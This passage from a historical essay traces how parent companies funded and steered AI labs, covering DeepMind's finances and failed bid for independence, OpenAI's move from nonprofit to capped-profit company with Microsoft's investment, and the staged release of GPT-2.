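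In the email, Brockman also called the "moral high ground" OpenAI's biggest tool. Keeping it meant trying to remain a nonprofit, putting more effort into safety, and refusing to join a close race that might end in disaster. He wanted the research community to see OpenAI as a lab that kept others honest and open. Rivals could outbid OpenAI, so a reputation for care had practical value, which gave the lab some reason to live up to it.

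### DeepMind's accounts, year by year

DeepMind is the best case for studying what a parent company would pay for, because British law required it to file public accounts. Alphabet, Google's parent company since 2015, also owned DeepMind, and almost all the revenue in DeepMind's accounts came from other Alphabet companies that paid it for research.

| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Revenue minus expenses | Share of expenses that revenue covered |
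|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | £40m | £164m | −£124m | 24% |
| 2017 | £54m | £334m | −£280m | 16% |
| 2018 | £103m | £568m | −£465m | 18% |
| 2019 | £266m | £717m | −£451m | 37% |
| 2020 | £826m | £780m | +£46m | 106% |
| 2021 | £1,365m | £1,254m | +£111m | 109% |

The figures for 2016 and 2017 come from DeepMind's accounts (2018), those for 2018 and 2019 from its accounts for 2019, and those for 2021 from its *Directors’ Report and Financial Statements* (2023). Interest and tax made the final losses a little larger. Bloomberg's *Alphabet’s DeepMind Takes on Billion-Dollar Debt and Loses $572 Million* reported £302 million for 2017 and £470 million for 2018. Hodson's lower figure for 2017, £282 million, is probably the loss before tax.

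By the end of 2018 DeepMind had debts of £1.04 billion due within a year, including £883 million owed to Alphabet (City AM, *Google-owned AI firm Deepmind suffers ballooning losses as debt mounts*). A company with outside lenders would have been in serious trouble, but Google waived a £1.1 billion loan in 2019, when DeepMind lost another £477 million (Thomson, 2020, *Google Waives $1.5 Billion DeepMind Loan as AI Costs Mount*). The waived loan seems to appear in later accounts as a "capital contribution" of £1,115 million, which is money from an owner that the company does not have to repay.

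DeepMind reported its first profit, £44 million, for 2020, when its revenue tripled and its expenses rose by only 9%. TechTalks' *DeepMind becomes profitable—and more enmeshed in Google’s business* (2021) could not identify which project had brought in the money. It cited an unnamed source who told CNBC that the profit might be "creative accounting", since DeepMind's only customers were other Alphabet companies, which could agree on any price with it.

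According to its 2022 accounts, DeepMind charged what it had spent plus a margin. Under that rule a lab earns more by spending more, and it makes a profit whether or not anybody uses its research. In 2022 DeepMind's expenses fell by £244 million and its revenue fell by £284 million. In 2020 its revenue was about 6% above its expenses, which fits the same rule, but in the previous four years revenue had never covered more than 37% of expenses. Google probably changed how it paid DeepMind, and the profit is almost no evidence of what the research was worth.

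DeepMind's transfer of intellectual property to another Alphabet company on 31 October 2019, as part of a wider reorganisation of the group, supports this reading. Corporate groups commonly pay a research unit its costs plus a margin when another company in the group owns the results.

Few organisations have had more financial freedom than DeepMind to wait and be careful. Between 2016 and 2019 it spent £1.3 billion more than it earned, and its owner, Google, covered the difference without making it sell anything. But DeepMind had no other support to fall back on, and its directors relied on a written assurance that Google would support the company for at least another twelve months. Such letters are routine for subsidiaries, and Google renewed this one each year.

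### What Google got for the money

DeepMind had a team, DeepMind for Google, whose job was to put its research into Google's products. Its projects included cutting the electricity used by Google's data centres and working on the voice of the Google Assistant, according to City AM's *Google AI unit reports huge losses*. The voice came from WaveNet, a neural network that generates speech. DeepMind described WaveNet in a paper in September 2016, but the first version was far too slow for a product. The team made it about a thousand times faster, and Google put it into the Assistant a little over a year after the paper.

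In 2016 DeepMind said its algorithms for cooling Google's data centres had produced savings of 40%. Some insiders told Hodson that such claims were overblown, since Google had used algorithms this way before it owned DeepMind. One Google employee called the claims an attempt to show added value. These sources were anonymous and may have been jealous of a favoured unit. Still, DeepMind charged Alphabet companies only £54 million in 2017, when its staff alone cost £200 million, so applied work did not pay for the research.

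DeepMind worked mainly on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, usually in a simulated world. As TechTalks pointed out, such a program often has to be trained again for each new setting, so the system that mastered the video game *StarCraft II* had little use elsewhere. Because its results were hard to turn into products, DeepMind had little reason to rush them to customers.

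### The terms of the sale

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for about $600 million. According to Hodson, Hassabis did not have to sell, because he had money and a plan to fund the research by making games. DeepMind had about £32 million in cash at the end of 2013. That gave it some bargaining power but would have covered only about ten weeks of its spending in 2016.

Hassabis used the bargaining power to ask for independence. DeepMind stayed in London and operated separately from its new parent. A person familiar with the deal told Hodson that the two companies also signed a legally binding contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. According to this person, it gave a panel called the Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core technology for artificial general intelligence, if anyone ever created it. Another source told him that all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind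 would not answer questions about the agreement and had not named the board's members.

If these sources were right, Google accepted an unusual limit on what it could do with a company it owned, but the limit applied to a technology that did not exist. As Hodson described it, the contract gave the board no say over the papers, programs and demonstrations that DeepMind was releasing. OpenAI's 2018 promise to rivals also did not cover the work it was releasing at the time.

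In November 2015, while planning OpenAI, Altman emailed Musk about a broader rule that, unlike the DeepMind agreement, was explicitly about release. The bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity, and researchers' employment contracts would refer to the rule. The email shows only that Altman planned this, and the rule would not have covered a model whose likely harms were spam or abuse.

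### The bid for independence

DeepMind's founders spent years trying to make the independence they had negotiated in the sale more permanent, even as it was shrinking. In February 2016 Mustafa Suleyman, one of the founders, set up a health division that planned to sell hospitals an app, Streams, that warned doctors when a patient was deteriorating. Because the work used patients' records, he appointed a panel of outsiders to review it. By the end of 2017 he had agreements with four large hospital organisations. In November 2018 Google announced its own health division and took over the Streams team, and the outside panel ended.

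DeepMind set up the panel because it had promised the public independent scrutiny. The panel lasted less than three years and ended because Google reorganised the health division. That division was also the part of DeepMind closest to having ordinary customers, which means the parent company took control just as the research began to look like a product.

The founders' proposals to Google included a partial spin-out, according to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021). They also proposed a legal structure like those used by nonprofit groups, arguing that no single company should control such powerful technology. In April 2021, Hassabis told staff on a video call that the negotiations were over. He added that an ethics board composed mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses. Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed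 to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021) quotes this account from a *Wall Street Journal* report, which relied on unnamed sources.

A board of Google executives was a weaker check on Google than a board that included all three founders. The founders' bargaining position had also worsened since 2014. DeepMind's £826 million of revenue in 2020 came from Alphabet companies, so an independent DeepMind would have needed its former owner to remain its main customer. Alphabet had apparently also made the founders wait two more years before they could leave with all their money from the sale, according to a source close to DeepMind whom Hodson interviewed.

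Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain in 2023. In August 2026 Demis Hassabis gave up day-to-day leadership for a role in science and long-term strategy. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) quoted Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over running the unit, on the need for "absolute intention and velocity". Three engineers told Fortune that the lab was losing some of its independence to headquarters, and one described the change as a small step in a continuing trend (*How stalled models missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling*, 2026).

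### Google Brain, Facebook and Microsoft

Unlike DeepMind, Google Brain was part of Google from the start and had no independence to lose. Its researchers worked near the product teams, and it had far more computing power than DeepMind. In July 2017 Sutskever estimated that Brain had about 100,000 graphics processors, the chips on which labs trained neural networks, while Facebook's lab had 15,000 to 20,000 and OpenAI had 600. He wrote that DeepMind had rented 5,000 from Brain for AlphaGo. These were a competitor's guesses in an email that asked for more money, but Sutskever had worked at Brain and probably knew roughly what it had.

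Brain published its most valuable work anyway. In June 2017 eight researchers, most of them at Google, described the Transformer, a neural network design that processes all the words in a passage together instead of one after another. OpenAI based its first GPT model on the design a year later. Google also used it for BERT, and said in October 2019 that BERT was helping its search engine interpret about one in ten English-language queries in the United States. Microsoft later said that large Transformer models had been improving Bing's results since April 2019.

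A competitor had therefore put Google's published idea into a search engine at least as quickly as Google had. Google lost little, because Bing had few users. The bargain with its researchers worked less well, because publication made them famous and other people then offered them money. Most of the eight researchers had left Google by the end of 2021, several to start companies.

Facebook kept its lab's policy of openness but moved the lab closer to the business. In January 2018 it put the lab and a separate group that adapted research for its products under Jérôme Pesenti, a former IBM executive. LeCun stopped managing the lab and became the company's chief AI scientist. In 2022 the company, by then called Meta, moved the lab into the division that made its virtual-reality headsets. The lab kept publishing after both changes, but its managers answered to different people and so would hear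 about different needs first.

A research lab could be excellent by the standards of its field and still not give its parent company what it needed. Microsoft Research had published freely since the 1990s. In December 2015 its researchers in Beijing described a way to train much deeper neural networks, which the field widely adopted and DeepMind used in a later version of AlphaGo. In September 2016 Microsoft combined the lab with the teams behind Bing and its voice assistant, Cortana, in a group of about 5,000 people. But by 2019 Microsoft's chief technology officer was worried enough about Google to recommend investing in OpenAI.

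### Papers, demonstrations and launches

At labs that published freely, a researcher's main reward for finishing a project was a paper at one of a few annual conferences. These had fixed deadlines, so a team that missed one might wait months for the next and lose its claim to be first. Reviewers looked for originality and sound experiments, and until 2020 they seldom asked whether a system could do harm. That year the largest conference, NeurIPS, began requiring authors to discuss the wider effects of their work. Before then, a researcher who spent an extra month studying possible misuse gained nothing at the conference and might miss the deadline.

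Product teams had to show in trials that a change to search improved the results, and a failure would affect millions of people who already relied on the service. This made launches slower than papers and gave engineers a reason to look for faults, but they looked for the ones that users would notice. A model that improved search would have passed the trials even if it also helped strangers write convincing spam.

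OpenAI valued public demonstrations more than papers. In his January 2018 email, Brockman named only two major demonstrations of working systems in the previous five years, DeepMind's AlphaZero and OpenAI's own program for the video game *Dota 2*, and judged that OpenAI compared well. The value of a demonstration also affected the timing of the *Dota* announcement. On 12 July 2017, Sutskever reported that the program could beat a strong test player but that opponents could exploit it "by playing weirdly". The next day, Brockman recorded an agreement with Musk to announce the result around The International, the game's annual championship. On 11 August, the program beat the world's best players in one-on-one games. That night, Musk wrote that this was "the triggering event" for the company's next step.

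The organisers of a tournament had in effect set the date, and OpenAI's largest donor was watching. There is no sign that the team skipped a check to meet it. Sutskever wrote that they were studying the weaknesses and trying to fix them, and that each extra day of training helped. The worst likely outcome was an embarrassing public defeat, which a team preparing a demonstration will try hard to prevent.

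### Protection and steering

Parent companies protected their labs much more from having to earn money than from reorganisation. Google paid for years of losses at DeepMind, and Facebook and Microsoft funded research whose results they gave away. Yet between 2016 and 2021, before it was clear how much money a language model could make as a chatbot, Microsoft and Facebook both brought research and product work under common managers, while Google took over DeepMind's health business and refused it independence. Hodson found that outside researchers privately wondered whether Alphabet's finance chief, Ruth Porat, who had already reined in other loss-making units, would rein in DeepMind next.

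This steering affected what the labs worked on more than when they published. In 2019 Hodson judged that Google had interfered little with DeepMind, and neither his account nor the reports of the failed negotiations mention Google setting a date for a paper. The only person recorded as pressing for a result by a certain time is Musk at OpenAI, which had no parent company and needed to impress recruits and donors. The large companies could pay researchers well without a major success every nine months.

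Companies also had reputations to protect, and this could slow a lab down. Some DeepMind researchers complained to Hodson that they had to get through several layers of internal approval before they could submit a paper. DeepMind's reason was that careless announcements might frighten the public about artificial general intelligence. Hodson thought the lab also wanted to control publicity that helped it keep its standing with Alphabet. This kind of approval gives a lab more time before publication, but it is a poor test of danger, because reviewers concerned with publicity might delay a harmless paper for months over an alarming title and quickly approve an easily misused method that sounded dull.

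## Why did OpenAI, founded as a nonprofit, turn to investors?

DeepMind could lose hundreds of millions of pounds a year because Google covered the losses, but OpenAI had no owner to do that. It started in 2015 with donations and a promise that its research would be free of financial pressure, and in 2019 it took $1 billion from Microsoft. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation on the forum LessWrong, collects most of the founders' public emails about the change and marks which ones OpenAI published and which came out through Musk's lawsuit.

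### The terms of 2015

OpenAI (2015) announced itself on 11 December as a nonprofit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Higginbotham (2015) reported in *Elon Musk, Amazon Create Artificial Intelligence Research Center* that the nonprofit had $1 billion in backing and would make any advances public.

Three days earlier Musk had told Altman that the whole point of the announcement was to attract talented people. In his draft, Musk admitted that the pay was low but hoped that the best researchers would care more about the goal and the structure. Nonprofit status helped the founders recruit, whatever else it meant to them. Altman had also considered how money might affect researchers' judgement. In June 2015 he proposed giving them shares in start-ups backed by Y Combinator, the investment firm he ran, so that their gains would not depend on what they built.

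Competition also explains why OpenAI announced $1 billion in funding. According to OpenAI (2024), Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk thought this would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. He told them to announce $1 billion and offered to cover whatever other donors did not. The nonprofit eventually raised less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from others, which was more than originally planned but a small fraction of the amount announced.

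In November 2015, Altman proposed that the board must consent to any dangerous release. Musk, another founder, replied three weeks before OpenAI's launch, objecting to the nonprofit structure without mentioning the rule. He thought an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it would probably be better. Seven years later, two board members learned from Twitter that OpenAI had released ChatGPT, according to depositions that GeekWire reviewed. Either the consent rule never took effect, or nobody thought it covered a chatbot.

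The founders also expected to become less open. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduces the announcement, which says that AI should be distributed as widely "as is possible safely". The version on OpenAI's site today lacks the word "safely" in that sentence.

In January 2016 a correspondent whose name is redacted in the court papers warned Musk that publishing AI research openly could be dangerous. Sutskever wrote that if AI improved very suddenly, and a safe version was harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything would help any unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build the unsafe one. He concluded that it would "make sense to start being less open" as AI came closer. Sutskever took the "open" in OpenAI's name to mean that everyone should benefit from AI. He thought sharing all the science was right for the time being because it helped with recruitment, and Musk replied,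 "Yup".

This exchange took place more than three years before OpenAI had investors, so investors cannot have been the original reason for its secrecy. But the public heard much more about OpenAI's openness than about the limits on it. When a *Wired* fact-checker asked in March 2016 whether OpenAI was giving away all its research, Brockman drafted an answer that left OpenAI free to withhold a dangerous technology.

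### Why a bigger computer came to matter

In February 2016, Musk asked for a significant result within six to nine months and "a high sense of urgency". He thought DeepMind's chance of building what he called a deep mind would probably pass 10% within two or three years. Sutskever, who was less worried about computing hardware than he later became, replied that the field lacked key ideas, which came from top people, and that large computer clusters helped but mattered less. If he was right, a nonprofit could compete as long as it could hire those people.

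By June 2017 he had changed his mind. He wrote that a lab can use compute to run one big experiment quickly or many experiments at once, and he attributed 95% of progress to the big experiments. In the past, a large cluster had helped only with running many experiments at once, so Google could try more things than a university but could not run a much larger experiment.

Then several groups learned to spread one experiment over hundreds of processors. They could now run an experiment 100 times bigger than one machine could handle in about the same time. Sutskever concluded that the smallest cluster a competitive lab needed had grown by a factor of 10 to 100. In OpenAI's own work on *Dota 2*, each experiment on the one-against-one game already used more than 1,000 processor cores, and the full five-against-five game would need experiments at least ten times larger.

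In July he added that breakthroughs had come from models that took seven to ten days to train. He argued that researchers lose track of what they were testing if training takes longer, and use a bigger model if it takes less time. The compute a lab can use in about ten days therefore limits what it is likely to discover. He compared researchers with slow computers to physicists whose particle accelerator is too small, because cleverness would not help either group.

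Sutskever's estimates of who had the machines were:

| Lab | Graphics processors, July 2017 | Compared with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Google Brain | about 100,000 | 167 times as many |
| Facebook AI Research | 15,000–20,000 | 25–33 times as many |
| OpenAI, after the expansion he wanted | 5,000 | 8 times as many |
| OpenAI | 600 | – |

He estimated that DeepMind had 50 processors per researcher, in addition to those it had rented from Brain. Even after the expansion, OpenAI would have had a twentieth of Brain's machines. He therefore also wanted exclusive access to new chips from the start-up Cerebras, which he hoped would give OpenAI an "overwhelming hardware advantage". Staff would increase from 55 in July 2017 to 80 in January 2018, 120 a year later and 200 by January 2020.

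OpenAI could afford the first step. The 5,000 processors would cost at most $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run for a year. That is more than OpenAI spent in 2016, but donors gave the nonprofit several times as much over its life. Funding the later years was the problem, because Sutskever expected hardware spending to grow exponentially and thought artificial general intelligence might take up to $10 billion of hardware in all. Starting from $12 million, annual spending would add up to that amount in about ten years if it doubled every year, or about four if it grew tenfold every year.

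His timetable favoured the faster rate. He thought that in as little as four years an overnight experiment might have enough compute to produce artificial general intelligence, and that finding the right algorithm would take two to four years more. In the same email he predicted that robotics would be "completely solved" within three years, and promised that within seven weeks OpenAI would solve the problem of adversarial examples, small changes to an image that fool a neural network. Neither prediction came true. His view that progress would depend on very large experiments has held up much better than his dates, but those dates made the need for money urgent.

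OpenAI's later account suggests larger sums than the emails do. In 2024, OpenAI stated that the founders had realised in early 2017 that they needed billions of dollars a year. In July 2017, Sutskever estimated in an email that all the hardware would cost less than $10 billion in total, and in August he and Brockman were considering raising between $200 million and $1 billion initially. Even these sums were far more than the nonprofit had raised. The phrase "billions per year" appears in the published emails only in December 2018, in a message from Musk.

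### Looking for money without losing control

On 13 July 2017, the day after Sutskever's email, Musk told Brockman that a nonprofit had been the right structure early on but might no longer be. Brockman and Sutskever agreed. Eight days later Musk forwarded a news report about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and said it might be another reason to change course. Brockman replied that OpenAI should remain a nonprofit until the end of the year, become a research and hardware company in 2018, and become a government project at some unknown date.

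The negotiations broke down over who would control the company. Musk wanted most of the shares, initial control of the board, and the job of chief executive. On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman wrote that he might end up with "unilateral absolute control" of artificial general intelligence, which they all feared Demis Hassabis would gain at DeepMind. They also admitted that the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had influenced their own decisions. Musk answered that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying. Within two days everyone had agreed to keep the nonprofit.

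Donations still looked possible then. On 22 September Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, told Musk that Brockman and Sutskever believed a determined effort could raise hundreds of millions of dollars. Altman saw a definite path only to tens of millions, but he said a donor named Holden might give $100 million if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. The donor, who had promised nothing, was probably Holden Karnofsky, who ran the foundation Open Philanthropy and was already on OpenAI's board. The message casts some doubt on OpenAI's claim that a nonprofit could not raise enough. It became public through Musk's lawsuit, and OpenAI did not include it in the emails it published.

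The founders considered at least five ways to raise more money:

| Proposal | What happened |
|---|---|
| A for-profit company with Musk in initial control | Sutskever and Brockman feared he would keep control |
| Much larger donations | Altman doubted that they would reach hundreds of millions |
| Digital tokens, sold in advance of computing time | Safety staff raised concerns and Musk refused |
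| A merger with Tesla | OpenAI's staff did not want to work there |
| Shares with a limit on investors' returns | OpenAI adopted this in March 2019 |

On 31 January 2018, Brockman told Musk that people who believed artificial general intelligence could arrive within ten years had an "appetite" for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing. OpenAI could therefore seek donations, but it could probably raise more from investors.

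### Musk's warnings and the Charter

Brockman was answering an email in which Musk said OpenAI was certain to fail on its current course. Musk had just received a chart from Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher who by then led Tesla's AI work. It showed that Google had submitted 83 papers to a leading conference, while the most active universities had submitted 20 to 30 each. Musk wrote that without immediate action, everyone except Google would be "consigned to irrelevance".

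Karpathy made the financial argument that night. He thought DeepMind had spent about $250 million in 2016, not counting compute, and might now be spending $500 million a year, which Google could easily afford. DeepMind's accounts suggest he was about right. He argued that OpenAI could not reach that scale on its existing funding, and that if it kept publishing without being able to compete, it might be helping Google "for free". He also saw dangers in becoming an ordinary company. Building a product would distract the researchers, and investors might push the lab "in the wrong directions".

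Karpathy preferred a merger in which Tesla's car sales would pay for OpenAI's research. He wrote about attaching OpenAI to Tesla as its cash cow, and Musk forwarded the line as "exactly right". OpenAI later used it against Musk.

Brockman wanted a large expansion too, with custom chips and a huge data centre. But he wrote that OpenAI should communicate that it was "not willing to destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race". These aims can be compatible. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader far ahead of its nearest rival can take every precaution and still win, so a lab that fears a close race might try to get well ahead. But at most one lab can be well ahead of all the others, and Google already had far more machines.

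The OpenAI Charter of April 2018 said that OpenAI had to be at the cutting edge of AI because policy and safety work alone would not give it enough influence, and that this would take "substantial resources". It also promised that OpenAI would stop competing with a safety-minded project and help it instead, typically once that project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

The Charter's promise to step aside applied only to a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project", and the Charter did not say who would judge this. DeepMind was the rival most likely to build AGI first, but seven months before the Charter, Sutskever and Brockman had shared Musk's fear that Hassabis might create a dictatorship. Unless they changed their minds, the promise may not have covered the lab whose lead worried them most. A report on index.vn says that OpenAI's newer statement of principles leaves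 out the commitment.

The Charter also predicted that "safety and security concerns" would make OpenAI publish less, as Sutskever had expected in 2016. It did not mention Karpathy's competitive reason, that publishing gave Google free help. Either reason could lead a lab to withhold a result, so when OpenAI did so, outsiders could not tell from the decision alone which one had mattered.

On 26 December 2018, ten months after leaving OpenAI's board, Musk wrote that without a dramatic change in execution and resources, OpenAI's chance of being relevant beside DeepMind and Google was 0%, "not 1%". He added that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that it needed billions a year immediately. OpenAI's resources soon changed dramatically, so its later success does not disprove his prediction.

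### Microsoft's doubts

Microsoft wanted OpenAI as a customer almost from the start. Hours after the lab's founding announcement listed Amazon's cloud business among its donors, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, asked his staff whether anyone had invited Microsoft. In September 2016 Microsoft offered OpenAI $60 million of computing for $10 million. The draft terms also required OpenAI to try Microsoft's software, give feedback and "evangelize" for it. Musk wrote that the terms made him feel nauseous, and Microsoft dropped the promotional duties, so at that point OpenAI could still accept a supplier's computing and refuse its conditions.

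A year later, in August 2017, Altman asked Nadella for much more computing, worth about $300 million at list prices, for the five-a-side version of *Dota 2*, and said OpenAI could pay for only some of it. The figure comes from Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn’t impressed by OpenAI’s early work* (2026), which drew on a thread released during the trial. Jason Zander, a Microsoft cloud executive, called the cost a "non-starter", and Microsoft declined. OpenAI instead got the computing from Google, the company it most wanted to beat.

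Microsoft's executives had doubts about the research as well as the price. Nadella could not tell what OpenAI was working on or how it might help Microsoft get ahead, though he thought the lab was pushing AI harder than Microsoft's own teams or its other customers. Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, had visited about a year earlier and seen no immediate breakthrough. By January 2018 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, was complaining that OpenAI treated Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs".

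Microsoft's executives also worried about losing OpenAI to Amazon. Zander's worst case was that OpenAI would move to Amazon, criticise Microsoft publicly, and then make a major advance and share it with Amazon. Scott feared something similar but was not sure that preventing it was worth the price. At this stage Microsoft was competing for a prestigious cloud customer, and its executives cared little about who built artificial general intelligence first.

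When Scott heard in March 2018 that OpenAI planned a commercial arm, he wondered whether its large donors knew. According to GeekWire, he could not imagine that they had funded an open effort so that its researchers could build a "closed, for profit thing" on top of it. In June 2019, he recommended that Microsoft invest in OpenAI.

### The Scott email

Scott explained his change of mind to Nadella and Bill Gates on 12 June 2019, in the email that later came out in the Google case. Confino (2024) noted in *A 2019 email from Microsoft’s CTO to CEO Satya Nadella* that the published copy is heavily redacted, and the missing parts may contain other reasons for investing.

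In the legible parts of *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019), Scott wrote that he had been mistaken to be "highly dismissive" of OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain while they were competing to play games well. He began to take them seriously when they used the same computing systems to build language models that Microsoft could not easily copy. His example was BERT-large, a Google model with 340 million weights. Microsoft had the design, but its computers were so poorly suited to the task that training its own version took about six months.

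Scott estimated that Google had already had BERT for at least six months when Microsoft began. Google had therefore spent a year putting the model into products and building larger ones. Its search engine had just improved by 10 percentage points on a question-answering measure that Microsoft tracked. Scott judged that Microsoft was "multiple years behind" in the scale of its machine learning. Bing was already using Transformer models, so Microsoft lacked the ability to train large models quickly more than it lacked the idea.

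Google had released BERT's design, code and weights, so Microsoft's engineers could see how long they took to reproduce the model even with all of this available. The open release therefore increased the pressure on Microsoft, much as knowing a rival's capability often does in the race model.

Nadella forwarded the email to Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, as a good explanation of why he wanted the deal. Gates preferred that Microsoft build its own AI. Nadella later testified that he and Scott chose OpenAI because its language models seemed more promising than other approaches. Knowing how the deal turned out may have affected how he remembered the reasons, but Scott was already worried about language models when he wrote the email in June 2019. OpenAI had demonstrated its progress on them that February, when it announced GPT-2.

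### The capped-profit company

By then OpenAI had a company that investors could buy into. In March 2018 Altman was considering shares with returns capped at 50 times the investment. Zilis reported that four or five large corporations were interested and seemed willing to accept the cap "just for access reasons", meaning to be close to the research.

The company, OpenAI LP, appeared in March 2019 with a higher limit. First-round investors, led by Reid Hoffman and Khosla Ventures, could receive up to 100 times their money, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. Hoffman had earlier covered salaries when Musk stopped paying, and he now sat on the nonprofit's board.

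The nonprofit's board controlled the company. According to the draft announcement that Altman sent Musk, only a minority of directors could hold a stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. Investors and employees had to sign agreements that put the Charter first, even if this cost them money. OpenAI planned to focus on research rather than commercial products, although it was open to licensing its technology if that did not distract it, and fifteen months later it announced paid access to GPT-3.

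Employees could now receive shares in the company whose models they built. In June 2015, Altman had proposed that researchers gain from unrelated start-ups instead. The board's rules dealt with directors' conflicts of interest, but a researcher deciding whether a model was ready now also had a financial interest in its success.

Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, with an option to invest a second billion. In return it got exclusive rights to supply OpenAI's cloud computing and a licence to commercialise OpenAI's technology. Hood wrote that the cap on profits was larger than 90% of public companies and that she was not sure it was "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". She expected most of the money to come from selling computing. The cap did not apply to those sales, so Microsoft could earn more as OpenAI used more computing.

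An internal OpenAI memo from June 2019, which GeekWire reviewed, gave investors approval rights over "Major Decisions", including changes to the company's structure, payments to partners, and any merger or dissolution. Votes depended on how much each partner had contributed. Microsoft, whose marketing requests OpenAI had rejected in 2016, had contributed 85% of the total, so it could block any of these decisions.

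The list, as reported, did not include the release of a model, but it did affect one of OpenAI's safety promises. The March draft said that OpenAI was willing to merge with another safety-minded organisation to avoid a dangerous race, even if its investors received nothing. Microsoft could apparently refuse such a merger. OpenAI might have argued that the agreements every investor signed put the Charter first, or it might have helped the other organisation without merging. Still, the nonprofit could once have agreed to a merger on its own, and now it seemed to need the consent of Microsoft, which had $1 billion at stake.

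### Necessity or choice

OpenAI says the cost of computing forced it to find investors, while Musk says Altman and the others took a charity for themselves. *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings* (Ortutay, 2026) reports Musk's testimony that by late 2022 he thought Altman was trying to "steal the charity". Musk also testified that the majority stake he had wanted in 2017 would have shrunk as OpenAI took on other shareholders. OpenAI replied that it had no assurance he would ever give up control of the board.

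Altman told the jury two weeks later that he had been "extremely uncomfortable" with Musk's demand for control, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). He also said Musk's departure had raised questions about how OpenAI would fund itself.

This testimony deals mainly with who should have controlled the company. In 2017 both sides thought OpenAI needed far more money and would probably have to become a for-profit to get it. In 2018 Musk asked for larger sums than his colleagues had requested. Neither side had much reason to ask the jury whether OpenAI needed to keep up with Google.

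Accounts of the founders' motives differ. *An Open Letter*, published by Not For Private Gain and signed by former OpenAI employees among others, presents the nonprofit as an attempt to solve the problem of companies developing artificial general intelligence for profit. The journalist Brian Merchant, writing for the AI Now Institute, argues that the potential for profit was a consideration from the beginning, citing early money from technology billionaires and Amazon.

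Brockman's private notes partly support Merchant's suspicion. The website 3DTested quotes him asking, "Financially, what would take me to $1B?" OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) replied that Musk had picked fragments out of context. Because Brockman wrote the notes for himself, they are good evidence that he thought about becoming rich. They do not show that OpenAI could have matched Google's computing without investors, and Sutskever's case for more machines does not depend on anyone's motives.

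That argument is sound, but it shows only that OpenAI needed investors if it was to stay near the front. By 2019 even Microsoft was struggling to train a model that Google had already published, so a nonprofit that received about $135 million in donations over its whole life could hardly have kept pace. The founders had chosen that goal in 2015, when they wanted someone other than Google to get there first, and Musk was demanding urgency more than a year before Sutskever worked out what it would cost. Once the founders knew the cost, they changed OpenAI's structure so that they could keep pursuing the goal.

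OpenAI's founders had a serious reason to keep trying to build large models. A lab with only small models might have had little influence over how Google built large ones, and could not have studied the dangers of systems it was unable to train. Another lab might still have accepted these limits and spent its donations on safety research. In the published emails, the founders argue at length about how to fund the competition with Google, but say very little about whether to compete at all.

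It is harder to argue that OpenAI had to turn to investors when it did. On 17 December 2018 Altman told Musk that OpenAI should have enough money for about two years, even with aggressive growth. Twelve weeks later OpenAI announced the capped-profit company. Altman had hoped to start raising money from investors in spring 2018, so his estimate may have included money they had already promised. If it did not, OpenAI had time to seek the hundreds of millions in donations that Brockman and Sutskever had once thought possible, although it would have fallen further behind Google if it had failed to raise them.

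## Did holding back GPT-2 buy any time?

In February 2019, a month before it announced its capped-profit company, OpenAI described a new language model, GPT-2, but declined to release the full version. It then released the model in stages, finishing nearly nine months later, in November. The delay kept a model of that size from the public for only about six months, because two university students published one before OpenAI did. OpenAI had no customers pressing for a release, but other researchers could make further waiting pointless by publishing a similar model.

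### What OpenAI withheld

GPT-2 had more than ten times as many weights as OpenAI's previous language model. OpenAI trained it on 8 million web pages linked from well-rated Reddit posts. Given the start of a text, GPT-2 could often continue it for a page or more in a matching style. But even on familiar topics, only about half its attempts were reasonable, and it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

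OpenAI announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). It also published a paper on the method, a small version of the model and the code for generating text with it. It withheld the training code, the training data and three larger versions, including the full model with 1.5 billion weights. It feared people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online and mass-produce abuse, spam and fraudulent messages.

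OpenAI knew that some researchers could reproduce GPT-2. It expected that withholding the model would only limit how many did so at first, leaving more time for discussion. It said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today" and promised to return to the subject in six months. Headlines omitted these qualifications, as in The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019), published the day the full model came out.

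OpenAI also held GPT-2 back to give the field an example to argue about before anyone built something more dangerous. Ten months earlier, its Charter had predicted that safety concerns would reduce what the lab published, and OpenAI now suggested that GPT-2 might be an early case. A lab can have this reason for waiting even if it doubts that its current model will do much harm.

### Four releases in nine months

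| Date in 2019 | Largest version available | What else OpenAI released |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million weights | A paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Samples written by all four versions, and part of the training data |
| 20 August | 774 million | A technical report and a model agreement for sharing unreleased models |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's writing |

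OpenAI at first gave the sizes of the three smaller versions as 117, 345 and 762 million.

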